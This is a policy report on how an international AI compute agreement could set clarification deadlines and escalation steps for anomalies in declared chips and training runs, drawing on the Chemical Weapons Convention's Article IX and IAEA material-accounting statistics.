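# Designing response deadlines and escalation steps for anomalies in declared AI compute

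## What would states declare about AI compute, and what is an anomaly?

An international agreement to limit the training of powerful AI systems would depend on declarations, formal statements in which each state sets out what AI chips it has, where they are and what they are used for. The other parties would check these against inspections, electricity readings, intelligence and informants' accounts, and sooner or later something would fail to match. The declaring state would then have to explain the difference. Arms control treaties already have procedures for this. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can ask another to clear up a doubt about its compliance and expect a reply within ten days. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, with the added difficulty that a forbidden training run can finish in weeks and its records can disappear sooner.

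No agreement in force in December 2026 requires states to declare their AI compute, such as how many chips they have, to one another, so the procedure has yet to be designed. Existing rules mostly apply between companies and their own regulators. The EU, the United States and China all have laws or initiatives under which developers report on what their systems can do. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that such self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military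 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The United States and nine partners also signed a declaration that month on protecting AI supply chains, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

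### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic used in AI, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, far faster than an ordinary computer chip. Analysts usually compare AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on NVIDIA's H100, which can do about 990 trillion operations a second. Engineers mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and link the racks with fast cables to form a cluster. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters.

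Compute is the amount of calculation that chips do, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, and a training run's compute is the total FLOP performed by all its chips. At full speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 H100s would need about 12 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

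To train a model, software feeds it a very large body of text or other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. The same chips can do both, so a cluster that serves customers this week could start a training run the next. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering users in text requires little traffic in or out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest capping the outside connections of small groups of chips, perhaps 128 at a time, so that each group can answer users but cannot usefully join a large training run.

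Developers can split one training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart caution that medium-sized clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a run that none of them could manage alone. An agreement that exempted such sites would leave an obvious loophole. Training and inference are also hard to separate cleanly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that developers may increasingly train on model outputs, in which case work that a log correctly lists as inference is also part of making the next model.

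### Why a limit would count operations

A training threshold is the total FLOP above which an agreement monitors or forbids a training run. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has also published a draft agreement, treat this total as a proxy for danger. They would rather base permission on evidence that a particular system is safe, but the science of AI safety is not yet developed enough for such a rule. The size of a training run sometimes correlates with risk. The EU's AI Act uses this measure, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

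The stronger, practical reason is that inspectors can count high-end AI chips without prying into much else. Baker and colleagues compare the inputs to AI by how specialised and how bulky they are, and high-end chips are both. Data and algorithms fit on a disk, while electricity and, to some extent, skilled engineers have many other uses. Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is a physical asset, and that states can put controls on it that they could hardly put on data or code.

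Any fixed threshold will become outdated as chips get faster and algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Baker and colleagues doubt that states could hold a given limit indefinitely. But lowering the threshold to tens of AI chips to keep up would bring consumer hardware under the rule, because a hundred high-end gaming cards have roughly the computing power of 33 H100s. As efficiency improves, clarification procedures would also have to resolve smaller mismatches.

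### Declaring what a state owns and what it runs

Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use. An ownership declaration would cover the AI chips an organisation holds and the clusters they belong to, perhaps through a registry of individual chips. A use declaration would cover the work those chips did. A full version would include model weights, training data, code, user prompts and the answers to them, intermediate results, and figures on how heavily the hardware was used.

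If an agreement only capped the number of chips a state may own, states would only need to declare what they own. A training threshold also requires them to declare how they use their chips, because identical clusters can be used to train below or above it. Compute accounting is the method for checking these use declarations. Scher and Thiergart describe its aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

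A declared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator's register attributes 7 million of them to customer traffic and small experiments, and checks confirm this, the other 200,000 could yield at most about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 7 per cent of a threshold set at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a forbidden run could not have fitted into that month's unexplained hours. But if the same number of hours went unexplained every month, their combined compute could reach the threshold in a little over a year. A verifier therefore has to carry unexplained hours forward from one month to the next.

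The two kinds of declaration reveal very different things. An ownership declaration shows where data centres are and how large they are, which an enemy could use as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A use declaration contains models' weights, code and data. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without having paid to train it, and the code and data show how to build a successor. The stored material may also include state secrets, such as classified intelligence or citizens' medical records. Harack and colleagues plan for armies and intelligence services to be among the users.

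The proposed remedy is to process the sensitive material on a machine that both sides have vetted and that outputs only a verdict, ideally yes or no. One version relies on Confidential Computing, a hardware feature meant to ensure that only a program approved in advance can read the encrypted data. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could break into present versions. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computations could not be verified with the means available when they wrote, but could be after about five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still describes the available mechanisms as uneven in maturity and in need of testing.

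An early agreement would therefore probably have good data on ownership and limited data on use. This difference affects how states answer questions as much as what they declare. A state can often settle a question about ownership with a delivery note, but to settle one about use, it may have to show the material it kept out of the declaration.

### Anomalies, violations and findings

An anomaly is a mismatch, not yet shown to be a violation, between a declaration and other information. A violation is conduct that breaks the agreement, such as a training run above the threshold or a cluster left off the list. Clarification is the step between detecting an anomaly and deciding whether a violation took place. One state sends another a clarification request, a formal demand to explain the anomaly by a set deadline, and the other state replies. A finding of noncompliance is a decision, by whichever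 body the agreement empowers, that a violation took place.

An anomaly and a violation can each occur without the other. Baker and colleagues describe a company that openly declares a deployment and hopes nobody will notice that it lacked the required approval. Every reading would match the declaration, even though the company had broken the rules. A clarification procedure mainly has to handle the opposite case, a mismatch with an innocent cause.

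Suppose the cluster of 10,000 chips should draw about 14 megawatts, including its servers and cooling, and the meter shows 17. A heatwave could explain some of the difference by increasing the power needed for cooling, and a job that works the chips unusually hard could explain more. About 2,000 undeclared H100s would have the same effect. Analysts cannot tell these causes apart from the meter reading alone, and they can estimate computing activity from power readings only within a margin of error. The extra three megawatts indicate a violation only if something forbidden or undeclared was using them.

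Suppose the usage logs of the same cluster have a gap of 36 hours. That leaves 360,000 chip-hours unaccounted for, enough at full speed for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or an eighth of a 10²⁵ threshold. The logging server may have crashed, or the company may have promised its customers not to retain any data, since some prominent AI companies offer a "zero data retention" option. If the agreement requires continuous logs, the gap breaks the record-keeping rule even if the chips were idle. Whether anyone used those hours for forbidden training is a separate and far more serious question, and a clarification request should specify which of the two it concerns.

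If inspectors count 9,700 chips where the declaration lists 10,000, the mismatch is beyond dispute, unlike one on the power meter. The missing chips may have broken and gone back to the manufacturer, or they may be spares in a storeroom. A clerk may have entered an order before the delivery arrived. Somebody may also have moved 300 working chips to a secret site. In most of these cases, the declaration needs correcting. Serial numbers and return receipts could settle the matter quickly if the state can produce them.

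Baker and colleagues expect some technical tests to flag anomalies that have legitimate explanations. Their mildest response is a request for clarification, which is far less severe than intrusive inspections or a forced pause. States would have to separate trivial anomalies from serious ones before sending anything formal. But they could not ignore the small ones, because a state might build one large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones.

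### The state answers, the company holds the records

The state that raises the concern is the requesting state, and the state that must reply is the requested state. An agreement may also set up a treaty organisation, with an Executive Council of member states that handles compliance concerns and a technical secretariat of permanent expert staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, checks declarations under multilateral nuclear agreements. An agreement could also leave verification to the states themselves, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly.

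Only states are parties to a treaty, but the cluster will often belong to a company. The ministry that receives a clarification request may know little more than what the company filed with it months earlier. The company has the logs, the repair tickets and the engineers who remember what happened, but it has reasons to be cautious about sharing information, mainly the fear that its methods will reach a competitor. A government without the legal power to demand those records could be honest and still unable to answer. An agreement would therefore have to require each party to establish that power in law before the first request arrives.

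Cloud computing adds another party, because the owner of a cluster often rents it to a customer, who may be abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power, AsiaOne reports. The chips in such a data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from another and run a job for a customer in a third. The host state is the natural one to ask about an anomaly, since its police and courts have jurisdiction over the building, but perhaps only the customer knows what the job was.

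Baker and colleagues would rely on reporting duties to assign blame in such cases. A cloud provider or host government can reasonably expect to notice a violation on its own premises before a foreign verifier does. If it reports the customer, suspicion falls on the customer; otherwise, suspicion falls on the provider or government itself. This is only a presumption, because a regulator with a small staff may simply miss a violation, and outsiders could not distinguish that from complicity.

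## How do the Chemical Weapons Convention's clarification deadlines work?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons. Its members run a treaty organisation in The Hague. All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which ranks above the Executive Council, and a Director-General heads the technical secretariat. Most checks are routine visits by inspectors to declared sites on agreed terms. The clarification procedure is for doubts that these visits cannot settle. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the negotiations, calls the procedure a "safety net".

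The rules are in paragraphs 2 to 7 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. They form a clarification ladder, a series of steps from a first question between two states to a decision by a treaty body. States have rarely used the formal route, so they have little experience of how its deadlines work in practice.

### A question between two states

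Paragraph 2 requires a state to answer another state's request "as soon as possible", and within ten days at the latest. A state that already has the records to hand should therefore answer sooner, although the other state would struggle to prove that a faster reply was possible. A state may also ask about a related matter that it merely finds ambiguous, without making an accusation.

The reply must contain enough information to answer the concern and explain how that information resolves it. Suppose trade records show that a state imported 200 tonnes of trimethyl phosphite in a year, but its plants reported using 120. Manufacturers use this chemical in pesticides and flame retardants, but Bernauer notes that it can also be a starting point for sarin, a nerve agent. Invoices would count as information, but the state would also have to trace the other 80 tonnes, perhaps to a warehouse of unopened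 drums, and show that the figures then agree. A state that sends only documents, without an explanation, has not properly met the deadline. The same rule would suit a gap in a cluster's usage logs. The state would have to send the fault report and show how it accounts for the missing chip-hours.

Paragraph 2 also allows two or more states to agree on inspections or other procedures among themselves. Two rivals could therefore promise each other faster replies than the treaty requires, without asking other members to amend it.

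### The route through the Executive Council

Under paragraph 4, a state can also ask the Executive Council to obtain the explanation. The Council must forward the request through the Director-General within 24 hours. The requested state has ten days after receiving the request to answer, and the Council must pass the answer back within another 24 hours.

The Council route is more public, because paragraph 6 obliges the Council to tell all member states about clarification requests, while two governments can settle a question between themselves without involving it. A government therefore has reason to ask privately first if it fears embarrassment or wants to protect the source of its suspicion, and to go to the Council if it wants other states as witnesses.

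If the requesting state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask the Council to obtain further clarification. The Council may then call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts from the secretariat, or from elsewhere if the secretariat lacks suitable staff. The experts examine all the available information and give the Council a factual report. If the requesting state is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council, in which the states involved may take part even if they are not Council members.

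Paragraph 3 lets a state ask for relevant information that the Council already holds, which might settle a doubt before anyone questions the suspected state. Paragraph 5 lets a state ask the Council to help clarify a situation that has raised concern about its own compliance, so an innocent state does not have to wait for a rival to make a formal request.

The last step is to request a special session of the Conference of the States Parties. Under paragraph 7, a state can do this if its doubt remains unresolved 60 days after it submitted its request to the Council, or earlier if it believes the matter is urgent.

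### Adding up the days

A state that requests clarification bilaterally, then goes to the Council without delay, should have two answers by day 22. This allows ten days for the bilateral reply, one for the Council to forward the request, ten for the second reply and one for the Council to pass it back. A state that goes straight to the Council should have one answer by day 12.

The 60-day wait before an ordinary appeal to the Conference starts when the Council receives the request, and it includes the 12 days of the Council exchange. A state that first spent ten days on a bilateral question can therefore appeal to the Conference 70 days after asking that question.

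| Step | Time limit | Latest day if both routes are used in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Requested state replies bilaterally | 10 days | 10 |
| Council forwards a new request | 24 hours | 11 |
| Requested state replies to the Council | 10 days | 21 |
| Council passes the reply back | 24 hours | 22 |
| Requested state gives further clarification | None | Open |
| Experts submit a factual report | None | Open |
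| Council meets in special session and decides | None | Open |
| Requesting state may turn to the Conference | 60 days after the request to the Council, or earlier if urgent | 70 (first day on the ordinary path) |

The state must wait until day 70 to request a special session of the Conference. Paragraph 7 refers to the general rule on special sessions in Article VIII, which *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (de Guttry, 1991) describes as it stood in a draft of August 1991. Under that draft, a state needed the support of one third of the members, and the session had to open within 30 to 45 days of the request. On those figures, the Conference might not meet until between day 100 and day 115. The exception for urgent cases removes the 60-day wait, but a state would still need the support of about 65 of the 193 members.

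### Steps without a deadline

The treaty sets no time limits for the steps that fall between day 22 and day 70. The ten-day limit in paragraph 4 applies to the requested state's original answer to the Council, and the provision on further clarification does not repeat it. A state could meet the deadline by sending a thin answer on the tenth day, then take weeks over a fuller one. The requesting state might try to start a new ten-day period by filing a fresh request, but the requested state could object that it had already answered the question.

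The Council does not have to set up an expert group, and if it does, the treaty sets no deadline for the experts to start or finish. The Council also has no deadline for holding its special session or for reaching a decision there. A few members who wanted to protect an ally could cause long delays at each of these steps without breaking any rule.

The 60-day rule offers some protection, because the requesting state can turn to the Conference while the experts are still at work. But the Conference has no final deadline for resolving the matter either. De Guttry reports one limit on delay in the 1991 draft. When members could not reach consensus on a question of substance, the chair could postpone the vote for only 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority would decide. He considered this limit very important because longer delays could make the Conference less effective. However, it applied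 only once an issue had come up for decision and did not speed up the steps before that.

Paragraphs 2 to 7 also set no automatic consequence for a late reply, and they do not require the requested state to preserve its records while it prepares an answer.

### Is the bilateral question compulsory?

Article IX does not require a state to question another state privately before going to the Council, or to exhaust the Council's procedures before demanding an inspection. Paragraph 2 encourages bilateral talks, saying that states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to settle doubts among themselves, but a state can approach the Council under paragraph 4 without holding such talks.

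Judging by the drafts, the negotiators seem to have chosen this wording with some care. They negotiated the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva separate from the Conference of the States Parties. In the 1989 draft, states "shall" make every possible effort to resolve doubts through consultation. By the June 1992 draft, "shall" had become "should, whenever possible". The new version also opened by stating that the consultation provision did not affect the right to request a challenge inspection, an on-site inspection made at short notice because of a specific suspicion.

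The treaty lets a state request a challenge inspection before, during or after clarification, or without seeking clarification at all. Paragraph 7 preserves the same right for a state that is waiting to approach the Conference. The 22 and 70 days are therefore time allowed for questions and answers, and a suspicious state does not have to wait for them to pass before inspectors can travel.

The idea of an optional first step is older than either draft. The United States (1983) proposed a step-by-step process that would begin with bilateral talks "if possible", and said that bilateral action should not prevent a state from turning to the multilateral bodies. Making the first step optional is practical because a state may have no diplomatic relations with the country it suspects, or may fear that asking privately would mainly warn that country.

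### Who judges the answer

At each stage of the exchange, the requesting state decides whether it is satisfied. It may seek further clarification if it "deems" the first answer inadequate, and it may request a special Council session if it "considers" the later material unsatisfactory. It does not have to persuade anyone else first, and the requested state cannot end the matter by showing that a reasonable observer would accept its explanation.

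The Council has a modest role in the early stages, taking note of the requested state's answer and passing it on. Its experts report facts, and these paragraphs do not require them to rule on whether the state has broken the treaty. In special session, the Council considers the matter and "may recommend any measure it deems appropriate". The Conference has the same power under paragraph 7. Either body might recommend that the state open a building or correct a declaration, but paragraphs 2 to 7 do not oblige the state to accept the recommendation.

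The requesting state's power is also limited. It can keep a question open as long as it likes, but it cannot make the Council appoint experts, and its dissatisfaction is not a finding of noncompliance. A case could therefore end with one state unconvinced, the other insisting it has answered, and no authoritative statement of who is right.

Some governments did not want the treaty's bodies to rule on compliance. The 1983 United States paper proposed that the treaty's consultative committee should take no decisions on whether a party was complying. A footnote in the 1989 draft records the similar view that members should not vote on a fact-finding report. Negotiators still disagreed about this in 1992, when they discussed how the Council should review challenge inspections. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), some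 delegations wanted the review to end in a formal decision and others refused. The compromise let the Council take further action without making a decision that the public might treat as a verdict.

### Where the ten days came from

The ten-day deadline for answering a clarification request was introduced late in the negotiations. The 1983 United States paper instead allowed ten days to convene a fact-finding panel after a complaint. The panel then had six months to report, and a state that was still dissatisfied could ask for a special committee meeting, to be held within another month. The whole process could have lasted more than seven months.

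The 1989 draft had a structure close to the present one, but with different numbers. It gave the requested state seven days to answer the Council, a figure in square brackets, which usually mark text in a draft treaty that states have not agreed on. The number of days for the bilateral reply was left blank. Bernauer's guide, finished in December 1989, also gives seven days for the Council route. By June 1992 the draft allowed ten days on both routes, and the period before an appeal to the Conference had changed from two months to 60 days. The final treaty kept these figures.

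Bernauer gives no reason for the seven days, and the later drafts contain only the new figure. He notes that much of the surrounding text closely followed a 1984 American draft. The *Explanatory Note* lists the clarification procedure among the provisions already agreed and discusses in detail only the hardest disputes, which included the timing of challenge inspections. Proposals for how long a state could prepare before giving inspectors access ranged from a few hours to six months. Clarification was much less contentious, perhaps because a state in a hurry could request an inspection instead.

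Any explanation of why the negotiators chose ten days is therefore an inference. Ten days gives a government more time than seven to find the right plant, obtain and check its records, and clear a reply with several ministries. Using one figure for both routes is also simpler. But there is no sign that anyone calculated the number from how quickly a state could make or hide a weapon.

### Why chemical weapons could wait

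Even without such a calculation, a ten-day wait was tolerable because most of the evidence would still be there afterwards. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) required states to declare chemical weapons factories that had operated at any time since 1 January 1946, and it had separate rules for munitions made before 1925 that might still exist. The negotiators expected investigators to deal with buildings and shells that were decades old.

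Stockpiles are also hard to get rid of. The draft gave states ten years to destroy theirs, and the *Explanatory Note* records a Russian warning that even that deadline would be hard to meet. A government that needs a decade to destroy its weapons openly is unlikely to get rid of a large hidden stock in ten days. The comparison is imperfect, because dumping drums in the sea or driving them to another province is much faster than destroying them safely under inspection. But dumping or moving them still takes trucks and workers, and may leave residues in soil, pipes or storage tanks that a laboratory can identify.

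A short delay also adds to the danger only gradually. A secret plant that makes 100 tonnes of nerve agent a year would produce a little under three more tonnes in ten days. That is a serious amount, but it is small compared with what the plant has already made, and inspectors could still find it along with the rest.

The wait was safest at declared storage sites, where routine monitoring would continue while diplomats exchanged letters. The 1989 draft provided for seals and sensors to detect any removal of weapons. If the equipment signalled an irregularity, inspectors had to determine immediately whether a malfunction or activity at the site had caused it. The seven or ten days applied to doubts raised between governments, not to alarms from a monitored bunker. Designers of an AI agreement could likewise require an immediate check when a seal on a cluster is broken, but allow days to answer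 questions about a puzzling intelligence report.

The delay carried more risk at undeclared sites, because a question could alert the suspected state and give it time to clean up. Negotiators recognized this problem when they discussed challenge inspections. Bernauer describes proposals to let inspectors patrol the edge of a site and search vehicles leaving it, so that nobody could remove evidence before the inspection began. The clarification paragraphs contain no equivalent precautions, so they rely mostly on physical evidence that is slow to disappear.

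An AI cluster also stays in place, but its chips look the same whatever they ran, and an operator can delete the digital records without moving any equipment. The ten-day deadline depended on physical evidence of past activity, which an AI agreement would often lack.

The same negotiators set much shorter deadlines for emergencies in which delay could kill people. Under the August 1992 draft, a state attacked with chemical weapons could ask the organisation for help. The Director-General then had 12 hours to alert governments that had volunteered emergency aid and 24 hours to open an investigation, which was to take 72 hours. The Council had to meet within 24 hours of receiving the report and decide within the next 24 whether to send further assistance. Together, these limits add up to six days, compared with the ten days a state had to answer an ordinary clarification request, although the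 Director-General could extend the investigation in further periods of up to 72 hours.

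## Which anomalies deserve a formal request?

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same ten-day deadline for answering every ordinary clarification request. A single deadline is workable when governments seldom make requests. Under an AI agreement, monitors might check hundreds of clusters every day, and most mismatches would have mundane causes, such as a broken sensor or a mistyped delivery note. If each one led to a formal request, ministries would soon treat all requests as routine paperwork, including the few that mattered. An agreement therefore needs a rule for deciding which anomalies warrant a formal request.

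### Where anomalies would come from

Many anomalies would come from compute accounting, in which a verifier compares the chip-hours a cluster used with the chip-hours its declared work should have needed. The chip-hours used are fairly easy to obtain, because electricity meters on the servers can show when chips were active. The verifier has to estimate the chip-hours needed, because it can count the operations in a declared job but must assume how efficiently the chips performed them. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work, ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent.

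A declared job of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 560,000 H100 chip-hours at 50 per cent utilisation, which developers commonly reach in training. An operator with less efficient code might reach only 35 per cent and use about 800,000. If the verifier assumed 50 per cent, 240,000 chip-hours would look unexplained even though the operator had declared everything. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that is achievable in practice and giving technical help to operators who fall short of it.

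Power readings also give a rough estimate of how many operations the chips performed. But training software often repeats a calculation because fetching the stored result would take longer, so chips perform more operations than the job requires. Temperature also affects the chips' output, which varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 model. A few meters can cover a whole data centre, but they also measure the power used by cooling and other equipment, which widens the margin of error. Power readings are also a poor guide to what the chips were working on, although Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could do better if they had temporary access to the code and could see the readings that known jobs produce.

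Devices that record the data passing between chips would come closer to showing what a job was, because a verifier could compare the traffic with the declared work. Covering all of a cluster's traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips, and the operator to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. Counting chips is much simpler. Inspectors can check serial numbers on a random sample to establish which chips are present and who owns them, but this does not reveal what the chips ran.

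Satellite images, including infrared ones, can reveal a large building that gives off a lot of heat but can't establish that it contains AI chips, so Baker and colleagues treat them mainly as a way to choose sites for inspection. National intelligence agencies can look for any kind of violation without the other state's cooperation. However, their evidence is harder for third countries to check, and an agency may be unwilling to say how it obtained the evidence.

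Whistleblowers can report facts that instruments cannot detect, such as the purpose of a job or an order to leave it off the declaration. Many people are in a position to know such facts. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A tip may still be mistaken or malicious, especially if there is a reward for it, and Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that someone else can confirm.

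### Innocent causes and the records that would confirm them

An explanation is most convincing when it rests on a record made before the question arose, ideally by someone outside the company. The table pairs common innocent causes with such records.

| Innocent cause | What monitors would notice | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed chips | Fewer chips or less power than declared | Fault log, repair ticket and the manufacturer's return receipt, with matching serial numbers |
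| Idle chips | Available hours with no declared work | The scheduling software's job queue and low power readings for the same hours |
| Restarted job | More operations than the finished job needed | Dated saved copies of the model and a log in which the same training steps appear twice |
| Clerical error | A declaration that conflicts with a count | Original invoice, delivery note or list of serial numbers |
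| Changed schedule | Declared work at the wrong time or on the wrong chips | Dated change order and the customer's booking |
| Faulty sensor | A jump, gap or flat line on one instrument | Calibration test and readings from a second meter |
| Hot weather | More power without more computing | Local temperatures and the cooling system's own meter |
| Service built for fast replies | Many chip-hours for little work | Response times measured at the customer's end |

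Restarts can account for a lot of compute. Training software saves a copy of the model at intervals, and after a serious fault the job resumes from the latest copy. If a 10,000-chip job fails two hours after its last save, it has to repeat 20,000 chip-hours of work. The repeated work can't be detected from the final model, so the log is needed to confirm it.

A verifier who re-runs a sample of declared work may also get slightly different results. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When models answer users, most of this variation comes from differences in how developers arrange their hardware and software, according to *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) description of its recent conference papers. A verifier with a record of that arrangement can reproduce the output exactly,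 so the settings file is the record to request.

Engineers could settle most of these cases without involving diplomats. The technical secretariat could query the operator through a contact the state has named, and close the case if the records explain the anomaly. Baker and colleagues point to earlier arms control research that favoured a standing commission of experts for such questions. Formal clarification requests would then be reserved for anomalies that this first check doesn't resolve, or that are too serious to wait for it.

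### Why most alarms would be false

A first check is needed to catch false alarms. Suppose monitors test 1,000 clusters once a day and the test wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. Even that demanding standard produces about one false alarm a day. Suppose also that a violation is under way on one cluster-day in 10,000, and that the test catches 95 per cent of these. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how often states would really cheat.

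In 100 days, the monitors carry out 100,000 tests, each covering one cluster for one day. Ten of these cluster-days include a violation, and the test flags 9.5 of them on average. It also flags about 100 of the 99,990 innocent cluster-days, so only about 9 per cent of the roughly 110 alarms are correct. Innocent cluster-days are so much more common that even a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent produces more false alarms than true ones. If violations were ten times rarer, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be correct.

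A detector's high overall accuracy is not enough to decide which anomalies deserve a formal request, because it does not show how often the detector raises false alarms. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that software that recognises training from chips' power and activity readings was right in 98.2 per cent of all its verdicts, but wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the runs that involved no training.

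One false alarm a day would mean 365 unnecessary formal requests a year. With ten days for each reply, about ten would be open at any time, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules the Executive Council would have to tell every member about each one it handled. The alarms still need follow-up, because each one raises the chance of a forbidden training run on a given cluster that day from 0.01 per cent to about 9 per cent. That easily justifies a call to the operator, but it is a weak basis for a public accusation.

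An alarm is much more likely to be correct if a second test confirms it. Suppose the second test also catches 95 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent cases, far more than the first does. Applied to the same 110 alarms, it would confirm about nine true ones and five false ones, so an alarm confirmed by both tests would be correct about 64 per cent of the time. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons. A heatwave could disturb two power meters at once, but it would not affect a delivery record or an employee's account.

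Repeated alarms at one cluster deserve particular attention, but after the second alarm the monitors should test the meter before drawing any conclusion from the repetition. If false alarms were independent, two in a row at the same site would occur by chance only about once every three years across all 1,000 clusters. But a badly calibrated meter gives the same wrong reading every day. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes such systematic errors from random errors, which average out when inspectors repeat a measurement.

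This arithmetic is harder to apply to intelligence and tips from staff because nobody has measured how often they are wrong, but they are still useful as a second test. If an employee names the week and building in which an undeclared job ran, without knowing that a meter there had raised an alarm, the monitors have much better grounds for a formal request than they would from the meter alone.

### What nuclear inspectors do with missing material

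Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. A plant that processes plutonium in powders and liquids can never measure it perfectly, so its books and its stock rarely agree. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF, and calculates it as

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 40 and ships 30 should have 110 kg left. If it measures 109.2 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.8 kg. To interpret that number, inspectors need its standard deviation, which measures how much the result typically varies through measurement error alone. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, explain that the accounting system raises an alarm when the difference exceeds two to three standard deviations. If the standard deviation here were 0.5 kg, a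 MUF of 0.8 kg would not raise an alarm, but 1.6 kg would, even with the threshold set at three standard deviations.

Inspectors choose the acceptable false alarm rate before the test, and the IAEA gives 1 per cent as a typical value. An AI agreement should also set this rate in advance, because a government that already knows the result will be tempted to argue for whichever threshold suits it. States could treat the first value as provisional. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA accepted its original figures, proposed in 1977, as planning guidelines, not requirements.

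The test applies only to material that the plant has to measure, such as powders and liquids. For items it can count, such as sealed fuel rods, the IAEA expects the count to match the records exactly and investigates any difference. AI chips can be counted like fuel rods, but the operations they perform have to be measured. A single missing chip therefore needs an explanation, though perhaps only a routine one, while a small shortfall in a monthly compute balance may not need one.

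Setting the threshold requires a realistic estimate of the error. For a gamma-ray method of measuring uranium, Burr and colleagues report that the random error calculated from known sources was up to about 1 per cent, but comparisons of inspectors' and operators' results for uranium in drums gave 2 to 4 per cent. Compute accounting has much less of a track record, so states should test it for some months on clusters that nobody suspects, and measure how much results ordinarily disagree, before they base formal requests on it.

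A statistically clear difference can still be too small to matter. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires certain nuclear plants to investigate and report a difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed weight, which is 200 grams for plutonium. An AI agreement could use the same two conditions. For example, the standard error of a monthly balance might be 1 per cent of available chip-hours, and the fixed amount might be 10²³ FLOP, which is 1 per cent of a 10²⁵ FLOP training threshold. At a 500-chip cluster, three standard errors would be 10,800 chip-hours, enough at full speed for about 4 × 10²² FLOP. A gap just above that would be statistically clear but too small for a formal request. At a 10,000-chip cluster, three standard errors would be 216,000 chip-hours, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so any gap above that would meet both conditions.

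The test becomes less useful as facilities grow. The IAEA considers that 8 kg of plutonium could be enough to make a bomb, and it expects an error of about 1 per cent at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handled 800 kg between stocktakes, one standard deviation would be 8 kg. Likewise, with a 1 per cent error at a 100,000-chip cluster, three standard errors would be about three-quarters of the 10²⁵ threshold. Large clusters would therefore need more precise measurements or other kinds of evidence. The US rule partly addresses this by requiring plants to report the standard error itself if it exceeds 0.125 per cent of the material in the balance.

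### Four tiers of severity

The IAEA also sorts problems by seriousness. A discrepancy is an inconsistency within the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe, and many discrepancies have an innocent explanation. The IAEA reserves the word "anomaly" for unusual conditions that might result from diversion or misuse, or that prevent it from reaching a conclusion about a state. This report uses the word more broadly, for any unexplained mismatch. An AI agreement could divide these mismatches into four tiers.

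| Tier | Example | What happens while everyone waits |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical mismatch | A declaration lists 10,000 chips, but the delivery notes add up to 9,990 | Usually nothing |
| Unexplained compute | A month's balance is 250,000 chip-hours short | The unknown use may be continuing |
| Signs of undeclared training | Power and network readings both fit a large run that nobody declared | The run may finish |
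| Loss of monitoring | Every meter in one hall stops reporting | The number of unchecked hours grows |

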